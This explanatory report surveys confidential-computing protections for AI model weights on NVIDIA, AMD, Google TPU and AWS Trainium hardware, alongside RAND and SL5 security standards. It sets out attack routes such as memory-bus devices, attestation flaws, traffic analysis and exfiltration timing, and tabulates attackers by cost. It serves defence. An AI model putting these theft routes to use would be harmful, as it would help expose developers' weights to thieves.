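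The same blog lists an attack from 2024, HyperTheft, that extracted model weights by observing patterns in encrypted memory, so weights can leak even when no key is stolen. A model that runs entirely on a GPU should be less exposed than one that runs partly or wholly on the CPU, because the GPU does its arithmetic in its own memory, which the host cannot observe in this way.

Unlike the memory-bus attacks, many software attacks have fixes that the CPU maker can distribute as firmware or microcode. A hostile operator has no reason to install these fixes, so the developer has to update the key-release policy after each one to make the broker reject machines with the old version.

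Errors in the attestation protocol can also defeat sound hardware. A recent example is attested TLS, which combines attestation with setting up a secure web connection. *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, from the confidential computing company Anjuna, explains that when a machine produces its evidence during the connection's opening handshake, the other side cannot reliably tie that evidence to the encrypted channel that follows, so the data may go to a different machine even though the evidence is genuine. Anjuna recommends producing the evidence after the two sides have agreed on the session key. Encrypting the weights' key with a public key named in the attestation report guards against the same kind of mistake.

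### The independent study of NVIDIA's design

When Gu and colleagues traced the traffic between the driver and an H100, they identified six kinds of data that cross the PCIe link:

| Data | What a hostile host can do |
|---|---|
| Control messages to the GPU System Processor | Read details of the message queue, and possibly reorder, repeat or drop messages |
| Memory transfers through the same processor | Distinguish large transfers from small ones by their timing |
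| Reports of memory errors | See when a new report arrives |
| Memory-management commands | Read and alter the queue for the first, signed commands, though the GPU should reject commands that the host has changed |
| Commands to erase memory | Read the commands and tamper with the signals that report completion |
| CUDA programs and their data, including weights | Unknown, because the software is closed |

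None of the findings exposed model weights or broke the encryption. The timing result came from 4,394 transfers during one virtual machine's lifetime. Transfers of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes, so an observer could learn something about a transfer's size but not its contents. Gu and colleagues conclude in their conference slides that NVIDIA's design secures bulk data, "but not always the context around it".

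In the July 2025 version of the study, the researchers described tampering with the queue for the first signed commands as a denial-of-service attack, which NVIDIA's threat model excludes. In the 2026 version, they treat it as more serious, counting it as an information leak and a partial loss of integrity, although they still expect the GPU to reject altered commands. They recommend encrypting the queue information as well as the messages, and either making operations take constant time or adding random delays.

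Gu and colleagues reported all their findings to NVIDIA's security team, but there is little public evidence of what NVIDIA changed in response. The only improvement they mention is that newer drivers use separate keys for erasing memory. The first version of their study already mentioned that change, so it may not have been a response to their report. The driver also creates a second new key that it does not yet use, which the researchers think NVIDIA may intend for encrypting the erase commands. NVIDIA does not name them in its public credits for flaws reported in 2025 and 2026. It may have treated their findings as design limitations instead of separate vulnerabilities.

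The study's largest gap is the closed-source CUDA path, which carries the weights. The GPU's firmware is also closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could not determine how the Secure Processor starts or why it can decrypt data but not encrypt it. They tested only one GPU per virtual machine, on an AMD server. Their results don't cover NVLink encryption, Blackwell or groups of GPUs, which matter most for large models.

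### What the design does not try to stop

**Flaws and insiders in the trusted software.** NVIDIA's driver runs inside the protected boundary, so any flaw in it is inside the boundary too. A 2026 bulletin from ADGM, Abu Dhabi's international financial centre, lists a flaw in NVIDIA's Linux driver with a severity of 8.8 out of 10. The driver could keep using memory after releasing it, which might let an attacker gain higher privileges and run their own code. Such a flaw is usually useful only to someone who can already run a program on the machine. On a server that runs only approved software, the attacker would first need another way to run code, such as a bug in the program that handles prompts.

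Once inside, the attacker could read the weights as the serving software does and send them out over the network. Sending a trillion 8-bit weights at one gigabit per second would take about 2.2 hours. If the operator's network limited outgoing traffic to one megabit per second, the theft would take three months, leaving far more time to notice it. An insider who can change the software before the developer approves it does not need to find a flaw.

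**Traffic patterns.** AES-GCM hides the contents of a message but not its length or timing. If a service sends each token to the user in a separate message, an eavesdropper can estimate the length of every word in the answer. With expert parallelism, the amount of data each GPU receives shows how many tokens the router sent to its experts. These patterns reveal more about users' prompts and answers than about the weights. A service can pad its messages to a fixed size, but then it has to send more data.

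Developers have to trust the chip maker to be competent as well as honest. Unmitigated Risk describes how Google found that AMD's microcode check used an insecure hash function, which let an attacker load malicious microcode on machines using SEV-SNP. The flaw was disclosed in February 2025.

**Theft before encryption.** Confidential computing cannot protect weights that someone copied before they were encrypted. Unencrypted copies may exist on the training cluster, in backups or on researchers' machines. If a developer protects only the servers that answer requests, a thief can steal one of these other copies instead.

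**Copying through the model's answers.** Anyone who can use a model can collect its answers and train another model to imitate them. The copy will have different weights and may be worse, but it will be good enough for some purposes. Hardware protection cannot prevent this because the copier needs only the answers that the service is meant to give. The developer can only limit who uses the model and how much, or look for suspicious patterns of requests.

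**Denial of service.** The operator can still shut the service down, but this does not reveal the weights.

### Which attackers face higher costs

The protection helps most against someone who controls the host through software. Before GPUs had CC mode, researchers reconstructed neural networks by recording traffic on memory and PCIe buses, as Gu and colleagues note. An administrator could also copy the weights directly from memory. With CC mode on, encryption hides the contents of the bus traffic, and an administrator needs an unpatched flaw in the CPU's protections or in the software inside the TEE to get the weights.

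| Attacker | Most likely route with CC mode on | Added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Remote intruder with an administrator's account on the host | Unpatched flaw in the CPU or the trusted software | High if the developer requires up-to-date versions |
| Administrator who cannot enter the building | The same | The same |
| Technician working with an administrator | Memory-bus device | Under $1,000 in equipment, plus expertise and the risk of discovery |
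| Customer or operator who owns the server | Memory-bus device | The same equipment and expertise, with little risk of discovery |
| State that controls the operator | Memory-bus device, or possibly opening the GPU | Small compared with its budget |
| Insider who controls the approved software | Malicious change before approval | Little or none |
| User who imitates the model | Ordinary access to the service | None |

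The equipment prices don't include skilled researchers' time, which is probably the larger expense for a first attack. They also come from attacks on attestation and on programs in CPU memory, not from a complete theft of a large model's weights. Still, an organisation with the expensive chips needed to run a stolen frontier model could easily afford both the equipment and the researchers. If a hostile party controls the building where the weights are held, current hardware may add weeks or months to the work of stealing them, but the developer shouldn't count on it to keep the weights secret.

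## Which AI chips have these features, and why others lack them

AMD's newest GPU, the MI455X, is the closest alternative to NVIDIA's confidential GPUs. AMD says it can encrypt the links among up to 72 of these GPUs in one rack. Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) also design AI chips, the TPU and Trainium respectively, but rely mainly on restricting what their own staff and software can do on the machines that host those chips.

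In the table, "not established" marks a feature that may exist but still needs confirmation.

| Chip | Root of trust | Protection of the chip's memory | Link to the host | Links between chips | Attestation that outsiders can check | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Blackwell and Rubin | In the GPU | Firewall, encryption unconfirmed | Encrypted | Encrypted | Yes | Shipping for eight Blackwell GPUs, unconfirmed for 72 Rubin GPUs |
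| AMD MI300X to MI355X | Not established | Not established | Possibly encrypted, with help from the CPU | Probably plaintext | Not established | Shipping, protected use not established |
| AMD MI455X | In the GPU | TEE, encryption not established | Encrypted, according to AMD | Optional encryption | Announced, procedure not established | In production, protected use unconfirmed |
| Google TPU, from Trillium on | Titan chip, and in the TPU itself from TPUv7 | Restricted access to the machine | Not established | Encrypted between servers, not established between chips | Planned, Google checks it internally | In use for Google's own service |
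| AWS Trainium | Nitro chip in the server | Restricted access to the machine | Encrypted path planned in 2024, delivery not established | "Secure" on Trainium2, according to AWS | Yes, for the server's software | In use |
| Microsoft Maia, Intel accelerators, Huawei Ascend, Cerebras | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

The chips in the last row may have some or all of these features, but a developer should ask the maker for documents and a working demonstration before relying on them. Intel's TDX protects the CPU in many confidential GPU servers, and Microsoft's cloud has confidential machines with NVIDIA GPUs, but this doesn't show that either company's own accelerators have these features.

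### AMD's MI455X and the Helios rack

AMD's white paper on the MI455X describes a root of trust in the silicon and a TEE with "Trusted I/O", which lets a confidential virtual machine accept the GPU as a trusted device. Like NVIDIA's GPUs, the MI455X supports SPDM.

AMD gave more detail at the Hot Chips conference. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the root of trust uses DICE, an industry method that ties a chip's identity to its firmware. The chip starts with a secret that never leaves it. At each stage of start-up, it derives a new secret from the current one and a hash of the next piece of firmware:

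Sᵢ₊₁ = KDF(Sᵢ, H(Fᵢ₊₁))

Here S is the secret, F is the firmware, H is a hash function and KDF is a function that derives keys. Each stage receives only its own secret. If an operator installs altered firmware, the chip derives a different secret and therefore a different signing key, so the operator cannot pass the altered firmware off as the approved version.

AMD's rack design, Helios, has 18 compute trays, each with one CPU and four GPUs. Twelve switch chips connect all 72 GPUs, and each GPU can send the others 1.8 TB/s, as in NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack. Circuits in the GPU's link interface can encrypt this traffic with AES-256-GCM. AMD calls the encryption optional, so a developer would have to check that the operator has turned it on.

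AMD says a virtual machine's protected area extends to every GPU it uses. A virtual machine runs on one server, so on Helios it can use at most the four GPUs in its tray. Each MI455X has 432 GB of memory, so the four hold 1,728 GB. That is enough for a trillion weights at 8 bits each, or three trillion at 4 bits with little room to spare. Three trillion 8-bit weights need at least seven GPUs, so two virtual machines would have to verify each other and agree on keys. AMD presents its confidential computing as covering the whole rack, but its white paper does not explain how virtual machines in different trays would do this.

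AMD also includes its network card in the protected design. Protected Blackwell GPUs must send data for other servers through the CPU at about 10 GB/s, but a Helios GPU can have three network cards attached directly to it, with a total of 300 GB/s in each direction. If a confidential virtual machine can admit both the GPU and its cards, protected models could run across many racks with far less delay. AMD has described the parts but has not confirmed that they work together this way.

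The Hot Chips slide listed SEV-SNP encryption for "external memory", which probably means the removable modules attached to the CPU. In *Most Powerful Rack-scale AI Infrastructure*, AMD promises "encrypted memory and interconnects" but doesn't specify which memory, so it is unclear whether the GPU encrypts the weights in its HBM.

More worryingly, AMD warned in a footnote on the same slide that a malicious hypervisor can undermine some of the current MI455X's integrity guarantees, which are meant to ensure that nobody can change data unnoticed. AMD said that data and models still stay confidential. The operator controls the hypervisor, so a hostile cloud company might be able to corrupt a model's answers. An attacker who can alter a program that handles the weights may also be able to make it leak them. Outside researchers should test AMD's assurance about confidentiality before anyone trusts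 it with valuable weights.

Helios is a reference design that other manufacturers build and sell. AMD expected them to deploy it in volume in the second half of 2026, and Constellation Research's *AMD makes case for integrated Helios AI stack with new GPUs, CPUs* reports that AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said it was in full production. Being in production does not mean that customers can use it with all the protections on. The published studies of confidential GPU speed tested only NVIDIA's chips.

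### Whether the MI300X has the same protection

The links of the MI300X, an AMD GPU from 2023, probably run at full speed but without encryption. Some unreliable web pages claim that the chip supports confidential computing at full link speed, but AMD's white paper on the MI455X makes this very unlikely. In it, AMD presents encryption between GPUs as one of several features it added after its experience with the MI355X, which is newer than the MI300X. AMD also compares the MI455X's TEE with those of its CPUs and network cards, but not with any earlier Instinct GPU.

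An operator may still be able to protect part of the data path with an AMD CPU. elsiejang1 describes connecting Instinct GPUs through SEV-TIO, AMD's method for bringing a device into a confidential virtual machine. This encrypts the PCIe link between the CPU and the GPU but doesn't protect traffic between GPUs. The GPU also has no protected area of its own, so the safety of the weights depends on the CPU and that link. A developer should treat the MI300X as unprotected unless AMD documents otherwise.

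### What the UALink standard specifies

Helios uses a version of UALink, an open standard for links between accelerators that competes with NVLink. According to the UALink Consortium's *Specifications* page, version 1.0 connects up to 1,024 accelerators. The consortium at first left security to other parts of the system. According to Synopsys' *Securing UALink*, it added a security feature, UALinkSec, starting with draft 0.7, as accelerators began to handle more sensitive data.

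UALinkSec can encrypt all requests and replies between accelerators. It is meant to stop an attacker who has physical access to the links or switches and may have left a device there to read or alter the traffic, according to the consortium's white paper, quoted in GIXtools' *UALink releases inaugural GPU interconnect specification*. Tom's Hardware's *UALink has Nvidia's NVLink in the crosshairs* adds that UALinkSec works with confidential virtual machines on AMD, Arm and Intel CPUs.

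The operator can leave encryption off. Even when it is on, the integrity check, which detects altered or replayed messages, is optional. Because the link carries memory requests, someone who knew the format of a request could, without this check, flip bits of the ciphertext to change the memory address and make a GPU read or overwrite the wrong data. A developer who wants to protect weights should therefore require both encryption and the integrity check.

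Chip makers can already buy circuit designs for UALinkSec to include in their own chips. SemiWiki reports that Synopsys offers one that encrypts and decrypts at the full speed of the link. Secure-IC's *UALinkSec ENGINE* describes another, which handles up to 800 gigabits per second. A GPU with the MI455X's bandwidth would need about 18 of Secure-IC's circuits for each direction. The availability of these designs does not mean that any finished accelerator includes them.

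The MI455X is the closest thing to a finished product. It encrypts its links with AES-256-GCM, the same cipher Secure-IC's block uses. But those links carry AMD's own Infinity Fabric protocol over Ethernet, and AMD names only the cipher in its white paper, so it is unclear whether the chip follows the UALink security standard, UALinkSec.

The consortium has also published a specification for switches that compute on the data passing through them. As with NVLink, these switches could not add encrypted numbers without the keys or a different kind of encryption.

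### Google's TPUs and Private AI Compute

In November 2025, Google introduced Private AI Compute, which runs its Gemini models on TPUs to process private data from users' phones. Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) describe the path of a request in *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*. They work for NCC Group, a security company that Google hired to review the system.

1. The phone opens an encrypted connection to an entry server, which runs in a confidential virtual machine on an AMD CPU.
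2. The entry server passes the request to a second protected server, which chooses a TPU machine.
3. The TPU machine decrypts the request and runs the model.
4. The answer goes through a third protected server, which checks it against Google's policies and for copyrighted text, and then returns to the phone.

The servers encrypt all traffic between them, and each verifies the other's identity before it sends anything.

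In Google's Private AI Compute system, the CPUs have ordinary hardware TEEs, but the TPUs do not. *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes a "hardened TPU platform" with privacy and security "comparable to a typical TEE". Google allows only approved software on these machines, gives nobody command-line access, and blocks outgoing data by default. The paper also mentions memory encryption and limits on which memory a device can access, but does not specify whether the encryption covers the TPU's own memory.

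Other evidence suggests that TPUs lack chip-level confidential computing. At a workshop in October 2025, a Google representative told elsiejang1 that TPUs did not yet support it. The newest TPU at the time, TPUv7, had a root of trust and secure boot, but elsiejang1 found no public documentation of memory encryption on it. Both accounts could be true if Google's protection comes from the software and hardware around the TPU.

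Google itself checks the TPU machines. A security chip called Titan attests to each machine's software, using keys that Google installs at the factory. A central system called Borg Prime compares this evidence with Google's internal list of approved values and issues a signed token to machines that pass. A separate key store decrypts the phone's traffic only for an entry server with a valid token. The phone has Google's public key built in, so it relies on these internal checks and does not examine the TPU's attestation itself.

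Google also publishes a hash of each program on these servers before the program handles users' requests. Outsiders can use these hashes to detect that Google has changed a program, but not to prove which program a particular TPU machine is running. Google plans to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a future release.

Ten consultants spent a total of 100 working days on NCC Group's review in 2025. They spent 21 days on the architecture of the whole system, including the TPU platform, and 64 reviewing selected parts in detail. This detailed work covered the encrypted connections, the entry server, the published list of hashes and the relay that hides users' IP addresses, but not the TPU hardware. AMD's confidential computing platform was outside the review's scope.

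Anderson and colleagues conclude that users get strong protection against malicious insiders, but none if Google itself decides to take their data. Stealing the data would require corrupting Borg Prime, the key store or the TPU hardware, which Google's procedures prevent any one insider from doing alone. The reviewers consider Google's ultimate power over the system unavoidable, because whoever designs the chip could add a hidden way to extract data. NVIDIA could do this too, but when a customer rents a server with an NVIDIA GPU, the chip maker and the cloud company are usually different organisations, so neither has complete control.

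Private AI Compute protects users' data while running Google's own models. The same restrictions should also make it harder for a Google employee to copy Gemini's weights from these machines, though Google doesn't promise this in its brief. Another developer who rents TPUs doesn't automatically get the same arrangement. The confidential machines that Google Cloud advertises to customers in its G4 series use NVIDIA GPUs. So does the service that Google runs for Apple, as described in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026).

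### AWS Trainium and the Nitro System

AWS protects Trainium with the Nitro System, the hardware and software underlying all its modern cloud servers. Special cards handle storage and networking, a security chip checks the firmware, and a small hypervisor divides the server into virtual machines. AWS's *Confidential computing* explains that the system gives staff no way to log in to a server or read a customer's memory. Engineers doing maintenance can use only a limited set of commands, which AWS logs and which cannot access customer data.

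AWS calls Nitro's protection confidential computing, but it works differently from the encryption in TDX or SEV-SNP. On a TDX server, an engineer who controls the whole hypervisor can dump the CPU memory holding a customer's weights, but gets only ciphertext. On a Nitro server, the engineer has no command to dump that memory. If someone replaced the hypervisor or the Nitro firmware with a version that had such a command, no separate encryption key would protect the weights.

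AWS encrypts the CPU memory on many servers as an extra defence against physical attacks. In the Intel and AMD technologies that AWS names for this purpose, the processor automatically decrypts memory for any software that can reach it, including the hypervisor. The encryption would prevent a thief from reading a stolen memory module, but it would not protect the data from hostile software on the machine.

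AWS supports its claims with a 2023 design review by NCC Group and service terms that forbid operator access. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) also describes a new component, the Nitro Isolation Engine, which keeps virtual machines apart. AWS has written 330,000 lines of computer-checked proof to show that no data can pass between virtual machines without permission. This is much stronger evidence than ordinary testing, but it covers only that component's code, not Trainium's memory or flaws in the hardware. A customer still has to know that AWS has installed the proved version.

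Customers can check some of the software. In September 2025, AWS made attestation generally available for its virtual servers, including those with AI chips (AWS, 2025). A developer can build a server image that nobody can log in to, and a security module in the Nitro System then signs measurements of that image. AWS's key service can be set to release the key to the weights only if the measurements match approved values. This protects the weights from the developer's own staff and from intruders who have stolen staff accounts. The developer still has to trust AWS, which makes the module that signs the measurements.

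AWS itself uses the same technology in Mantle, the software that runs models for its Bedrock service. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes attestation for the Mantle services that handle model weights.

AWS planned to go further with Trainium. In 2024, it listed encryption of all exposed links between devices as a requirement for secure AI hardware, and said that Trainium2 offered secure communication between chips. It also planned an encrypted route for weights and data from the customer to the accelerator. The attestation service is an important part of that plan. AWS has not publicly specified which cipher the chip links use, who holds the keys, or whether encryption continues all the way into the chip. elsiejang1 also found no documented memory encryption on Trainium comparable to NVIDIA's protection.

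The Nitro design has one advantage for large models. AWS says its network cards encrypt RDMA traffic between servers without slowing it down, while a protected Blackwell server has to send such traffic through its CPU. AWS can do this because its design treats the network card as trusted. The encryption therefore doesn't protect a developer's data from AWS, because AWS's own hardware handles the data before encrypting it.

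### Why support is not universal

Lack of demand is the best-documented reason. The Google representative said that more demand might put confidential computing on the TPU's roadmap, and NVIDIA began its research around 2019 because one customer asked for it. But in May 2024, OpenAI called for confidential computing on accelerators, and Google DeepMind listed TPUs with this feature among the measures for its highest security level. TPUs still lacked it 17 months later. It seems that a few important customers wanted the feature, but too few buyers would pay more for it or switch to another chip to get it.

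AI chips take years to design, so a company that decides late to add confidential computing may have to wait years to offer it. NVIDIA took about four years from the start of its research to the first H100s with confidential mode. If Google had decided to add a confidential mode at the time of the workshop, a similar schedule would deliver the first chips around 2029. Later chips can take less time because the standards and ready-made circuits now exist. Still, a company has to fix most of a chip's features long before customers can use it. AWS, for example, announced Trainium4 in 2025 and expects the first servers in the second half of 2027 (Haranas 2026, *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*).

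Chip area better explains why few chips encrypt memory than why some lack link encryption. AMD's MI455X needs about 57 AES circuits to encrypt the data it sends to other GPUs, the same as a Rubin GPU, but it would need about 728 to encrypt its 23.3 TB/s of HBM traffic. AMD included link encryption despite the area it takes up, and other companies can buy suitable designs for it. Chip makers do not publish what these circuits cost them, so it is hard to tell how often cost is the reason for leaving them out.

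Some accelerators depend on another company's CPU, as NVIDIA's did while its own Grace CPU lacked confidential computing. Firmware and drivers can delay a launch further, as they did for groups of Blackwell GPUs. AMD has an advantage because it makes the CPU, GPU and network card for Helios, and designed them together. Dependence on other companies' hardware is probably an important reason why small chip companies lack these features, since they have to work with whatever servers their customers own. It is a less convincing explanation for Google and AWS, which control their servers' design and software.

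Protection also makes faults harder to find. NVIDIA's confidential mode turns off performance counters and other tools engineers normally use. In Google's Private AI Compute, staff can't open a command line even in an emergency, and the system removes as much user data as possible from crash reports. AWS has done without operator logins since 2017. Difficult debugging may delay a product or make it more expensive, but these examples suggest large companies can tolerate it.

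The last reason is that a cloud company may see little point in protecting data from itself. The survey fits this explanation well. NVIDIA and AMD sell chips to companies that install them in buildings owned by others, and both have built encryption into their newest products. Google and AWS mostly run their own chips in their own data centres, where they can restrict their staff and control who enters. Both clearly worry about insiders, but they have found ways to limit what insiders can do without a new chip.

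This reasoning is weaker when the weights belong to someone else, such as Anthropic, which trains and runs its models on both TPUs and Trainium. It will also weaken as Amazon starts to sell chips. Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026) report in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* that Amazon will sell Trainium3 to outside buyers in 2027. AWS's promise that no operator has access covers AWS's own servers. In another company's building, that company's staff would be the operators, and the developer would need protection built into the chip.

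### Models that run on several kinds of chip

A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a developer who uses several kinds of chip has to defend all of them. Suppose a developer runs the same model on three platforms, and the chances of theft from each in a given year are p₁, p₂ and p₃. If the thefts are independent of one another, the chance of losing the weights is:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)

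If the risks on three platforms were 1%, 1% and 10% (invented figures), the total risk would be 11.8%. Halving the risk on the worst platform would reduce the total to 6.9%, while making the other two perfectly safe would reduce it only to 10%. Spending money on the weakest platform therefore reduces the total risk most, though removing the model from that platform may cost even less.

Which platform is weakest depends on the attacker. A Trainium server in a guarded AWS data centre may be safer from memory-bus attacks than an NVIDIA server in a customer's own building. If the developer fears that AWS will take the weights, or that a government will order it to, Trainium offers less protection than a confidential GPU, because AWS controls the hardware, the software and the evidence about both.

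A developer can keep its most valuable model on the platforms with the best protection and run smaller or older models on the rest. elsiejang1 warns that this separation gets harder to maintain as a company adds more kinds of hardware. If protected chips run short during a busy period, staff might be tempted to make an exception, and one exception is enough to expose the weights. The key broker should enforce the rule automatically by releasing the most valuable model's key only to the best-protected platforms.

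Each platform should also have its own encrypted copy of the weights with its own key. If researchers find a serious flaw in one type of chip, the developer can stop releasing that platform's key without interrupting service on the others. This does not recover weights already stolen, but it limits how long attackers can use the flaw.

For developers who have to use accelerators without a TEE, Pattern Labs and Anthropic have described a fallback in which a TEE on the CPU acts as a bridge to the accelerator. The CPU side can verify the software and decrypt the weights, while the rest of the system has to prevent anyone else from reaching the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic acknowledge that the design is not completely secure and that side channels may leak information. It is better than loading the weights from an ordinary server, but it is not equivalent to a protected GPU.

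Even the best current chips don't meet the recommendations that the research organisation RAND published in 2024 for protecting weights from highly capable attackers. According to elsiejang1, these call for a TEE that resists physical attacks, a key that the TEE creates and never releases, and audited code that can output only the model's answers. Developers can restrict the code on several of today's platforms. Physical resistance is much harder to add, because it depends on the server's CPU and memory as well as the accelerator.

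## Who is paying for further development, and what research could speed it

Chip makers and cloud companies develop confidential computing and recover the cost from their customers. People and businesses that use AI want to hide their prompts from the provider, while AI developers want to hide their weights from cloud companies and thieves. Both groups need the same GPU mode, attestation and encrypted links, so customers who care only about privacy also help pay to protect weights.

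### Customers who want their prompts hidden

Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 to handle AI requests too demanding for a phone. The system ran only on Apple's chips until June 2026, when Apple began extending it to NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs and Intel CPUs in Google's cloud. Apple wants to prevent anyone, including its own staff and Google's, from reading a user's request.

Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes several protections beyond ordinary confidential computing. Apple includes all the host's software in the trusted computing base and plans to publish every program for inspection. It also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of the Google servers in the system. If Apple's devices reject any machine missing from the ledger, an attacker gains nothing from an attestation key stolen from a server bought elsewhere. For any component that could leak user data, attestation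 depends on roots of trust from at least two independent vendors, so one stolen key cannot forge it.

Apple's stated goal is to protect users' data, not the weights. Google helped build these models, so Apple has less reason to hide the weights from Google than an independent developer would. InfoQ (2026) reports that the companies have not disclosed the financial terms or how much capacity Apple has reserved.

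Other customers may benefit from Apple's order. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, who work for Google, expect the improvements to reach all of Google's cloud customers. Google has also begun previewing confidential machines with RTX PRO 6000 GPUs, which are cheaper than H100s.

Cohere added confidential computing to Model Vault on 16 September 2026 at no extra charge, according to Kerner. Cohere therefore has to cover the cost of the lost speed from its ordinary prices, presumably in the hope of winning more customers. Kerner connects demand for confidential computing to two disputes. NVIDIA, Palantir and Booz Allen Hamilton had reportedly restricted their use of Anthropic's models after Anthropic changed how long it keeps data, and OpenAI could not rule out that a mathematician's private work had helped its model solve part of a famous problem.

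Lawsuits give AI providers their own reason to fund confidential computing, because a provider that cannot read its users' chats has much less to hand over to a court. The essay *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* describes how a copyright case brought by the New York Times compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats. OpenAI has since said that it plans to let users encrypt their messages so that even OpenAI cannot read them.

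| Service | What it protects | From whom |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute on Google Cloud | User data | Google, Apple and intruders |
| Cohere's Model Vault | User data | Cohere and the cloud company |
| Gemini on customers' own servers | User data and weights | Google cannot read the prompts, and the customer cannot copy the weights |
| Confidential GPU machines rented from Google or Microsoft | Whatever the tenant loads, including weights | The cloud company |
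| Google's Private AI Compute | User data | Google's staff and intruders |

Google and NVIDIA announced in April 2025 that they would offer Gemini on customers' own servers, using Blackwell systems with confidential computing. This is the clearest case of demand for protecting both customer data and model weights in one product. A bank, for example, could use Gemini without sending its records to Google, and Google could deliver the model without giving the bank a readable copy.

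Demand for privacy does not always lead companies to pay for better chips. *Google's Private AI Compute Mirrors Apple's Approach to Secure Cloud AI* (Clarke, 2025) presents Private AI Compute as Google's response to Apple, but Google built it on TPUs without chip-level confidential computing and locked down the machines around them instead.

### What privacy customers will not pay for

An attacker who breaks into one of 1,000 identical servers, each holding a full copy of a model, sees about 0.1% of users' requests but gets all of the weights. Apple reduces the privacy risk further by preventing an attacker from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised machine. Spreading requests across servers does not protect the weights, because every server needs them.

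A developer therefore needs each machine to be much harder to break into than a privacy customer does, especially for someone with physical access. Privacy is also no reason to protect a training cluster that handles no customer prompts. Money from privacy customers is likely to improve attestation, serving software and protection on small groups of GPUs, but is less likely to pay for tamper-resistant servers or confidential training on thousands of chips.

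Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that users want proof that a program does not store their prompts, while the model's developer wants proof that it cannot export the weights. One published program can satisfy both if it is a general-purpose loader that contains no secrets, and the developer supplies the architecture and weights as encrypted data.

### RAND's security levels

The best-known case for protecting weights is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND based on interviews with more than 30 experts. It cites reported training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a stolen model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens at the time. The cost of training leading models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, according to Epoch AI research cited by VentureBeat.

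RAND defines five security levels (SL) by the attackers each should stop:

| Level | Attackers | Examples of what RAND asks for |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted storage and access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | Weights kept only on servers, with hardware keys for staff access |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Access only through interfaces that make copying difficult |
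| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state groups | Confidential computing and hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, with eight independent layers of security |

The experts disagreed about much of SL4 and SL5. Some thought SL3 was enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. But RAND found "overwhelming agreement" that confidential computing was the next strategic step, though it was not ready for production in mid-2024.

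Current products only partly meet RAND's three conditions for such a TEE. Servers do not yet resist physical attacks. Developers can limit the TEE to audited code that outputs only the model's answers, if they accept slower software changes. RAND also wants the TEE to create the weights' encryption key and never release it, whereas NVIDIA's reference design keeps the key in an outside store. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that RAND's condition effectively requires a key store inside the TEE, which is difficult because some TEEs have no private storage that survives a restart. An operator could keep one TEE running permanently with the key in its encrypted memory, but someone with a device attached to the memory bus might then steal the key.

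SecurityWeek reported in 2024 that RAND's more demanding measures, such as hardware that uses the weights without letting a decrypted copy leave, could take five years.

### The newer standards

The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants AI developers to be able to reach the highest security level by 2028 or 2029. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They consider an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, a budget of up to $1 billion and several years to work. Security officers from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse every requirement.

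The draft covers measures that take years to prepare, including features that accelerators should have:

- a root of trust in the chip, with its own identity and key storage
- memory that the accelerator itself closes to the host, whatever the host's software does
- encrypted links between accelerators
- protection against tampering with the processor and its memory
- a check that only authorised code runs

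Thiergart and colleagues find that NVIDIA's Blackwell does not meet every requirement on the list. Its memory isolation and code checks depend on a TEE in the CPU, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes some physical attacks.

They also ask for many measures unrelated to chips. The weights would stay in enclaves on a network with no outside connection, and each enclave would have to fit in one building. A physical limit on outgoing bandwidth would slow a thief even if every other defence failed, but it would also make it hard to train one model across several sites.

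RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the research ideas behind a model and lists 44 ways they could leak. Confidential computing does little to prevent most of these leaks, since a researcher can give away an important idea in a short conversation.

### What leading developers say about their own weights

OpenAI made the most direct request to chip makers in *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024), which lists trusted computing for accelerators first among six proposed measures. OpenAI wanted each GPU to have a cryptographic identity, so that a developer could encrypt weights for particular GPUs and a stolen file would be useless on others. It called for investment in hardware and software, and warned that GPUs would probably have security flaws, as CPUs had.

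Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, published alongside its 2025 paper with Pattern Labs, describes a design in which a small loader runs in a separate virtual machine and only this loader can decrypt the weights. The rest of the serving software treats the loader as a "virtual accelerator" and sends it encrypted data. The loader accepts only programs signed by a secure build server, which ensures that several engineers have reviewed them. Engineers can then change most of the serving software frequently without putting the weights at risk.

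Anthropic acknowledged that methods for sharing encrypted CPU memory with an accelerator were not yet well established, so it would rely on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the hypervisor. It asked chip designers who had not yet added confidential computing to do so.

By 2026, Anthropic was putting more weight in its public plans on measures other than confidential computing. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated on 19 October 2026, adds goals for securing data centres physically and for securing its computing platforms, because the company is building more of its own sites. Anthropic also plans to run some models in isolated environments soon, although in May it had doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. The public goals do not mention confidential computing, but Anthropic removed some details for security reasons, so it may still be using the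 technology.

OpenAI still appears interested. In 2026, it advertised for a hardware security architect to align partners' products with its "trusted computing and cryptographic requirements". It also plans data centres in partner countries, where it may not control the staff. In its security policy for these sites, OpenAI warns that some advanced models may carry risks incompatible with certain locations. Better hardware protection could make it willing to run them in more places.

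These statements show that developers want the technology, but not that any leading developer now keeps its most valuable weights only on confidential hardware.

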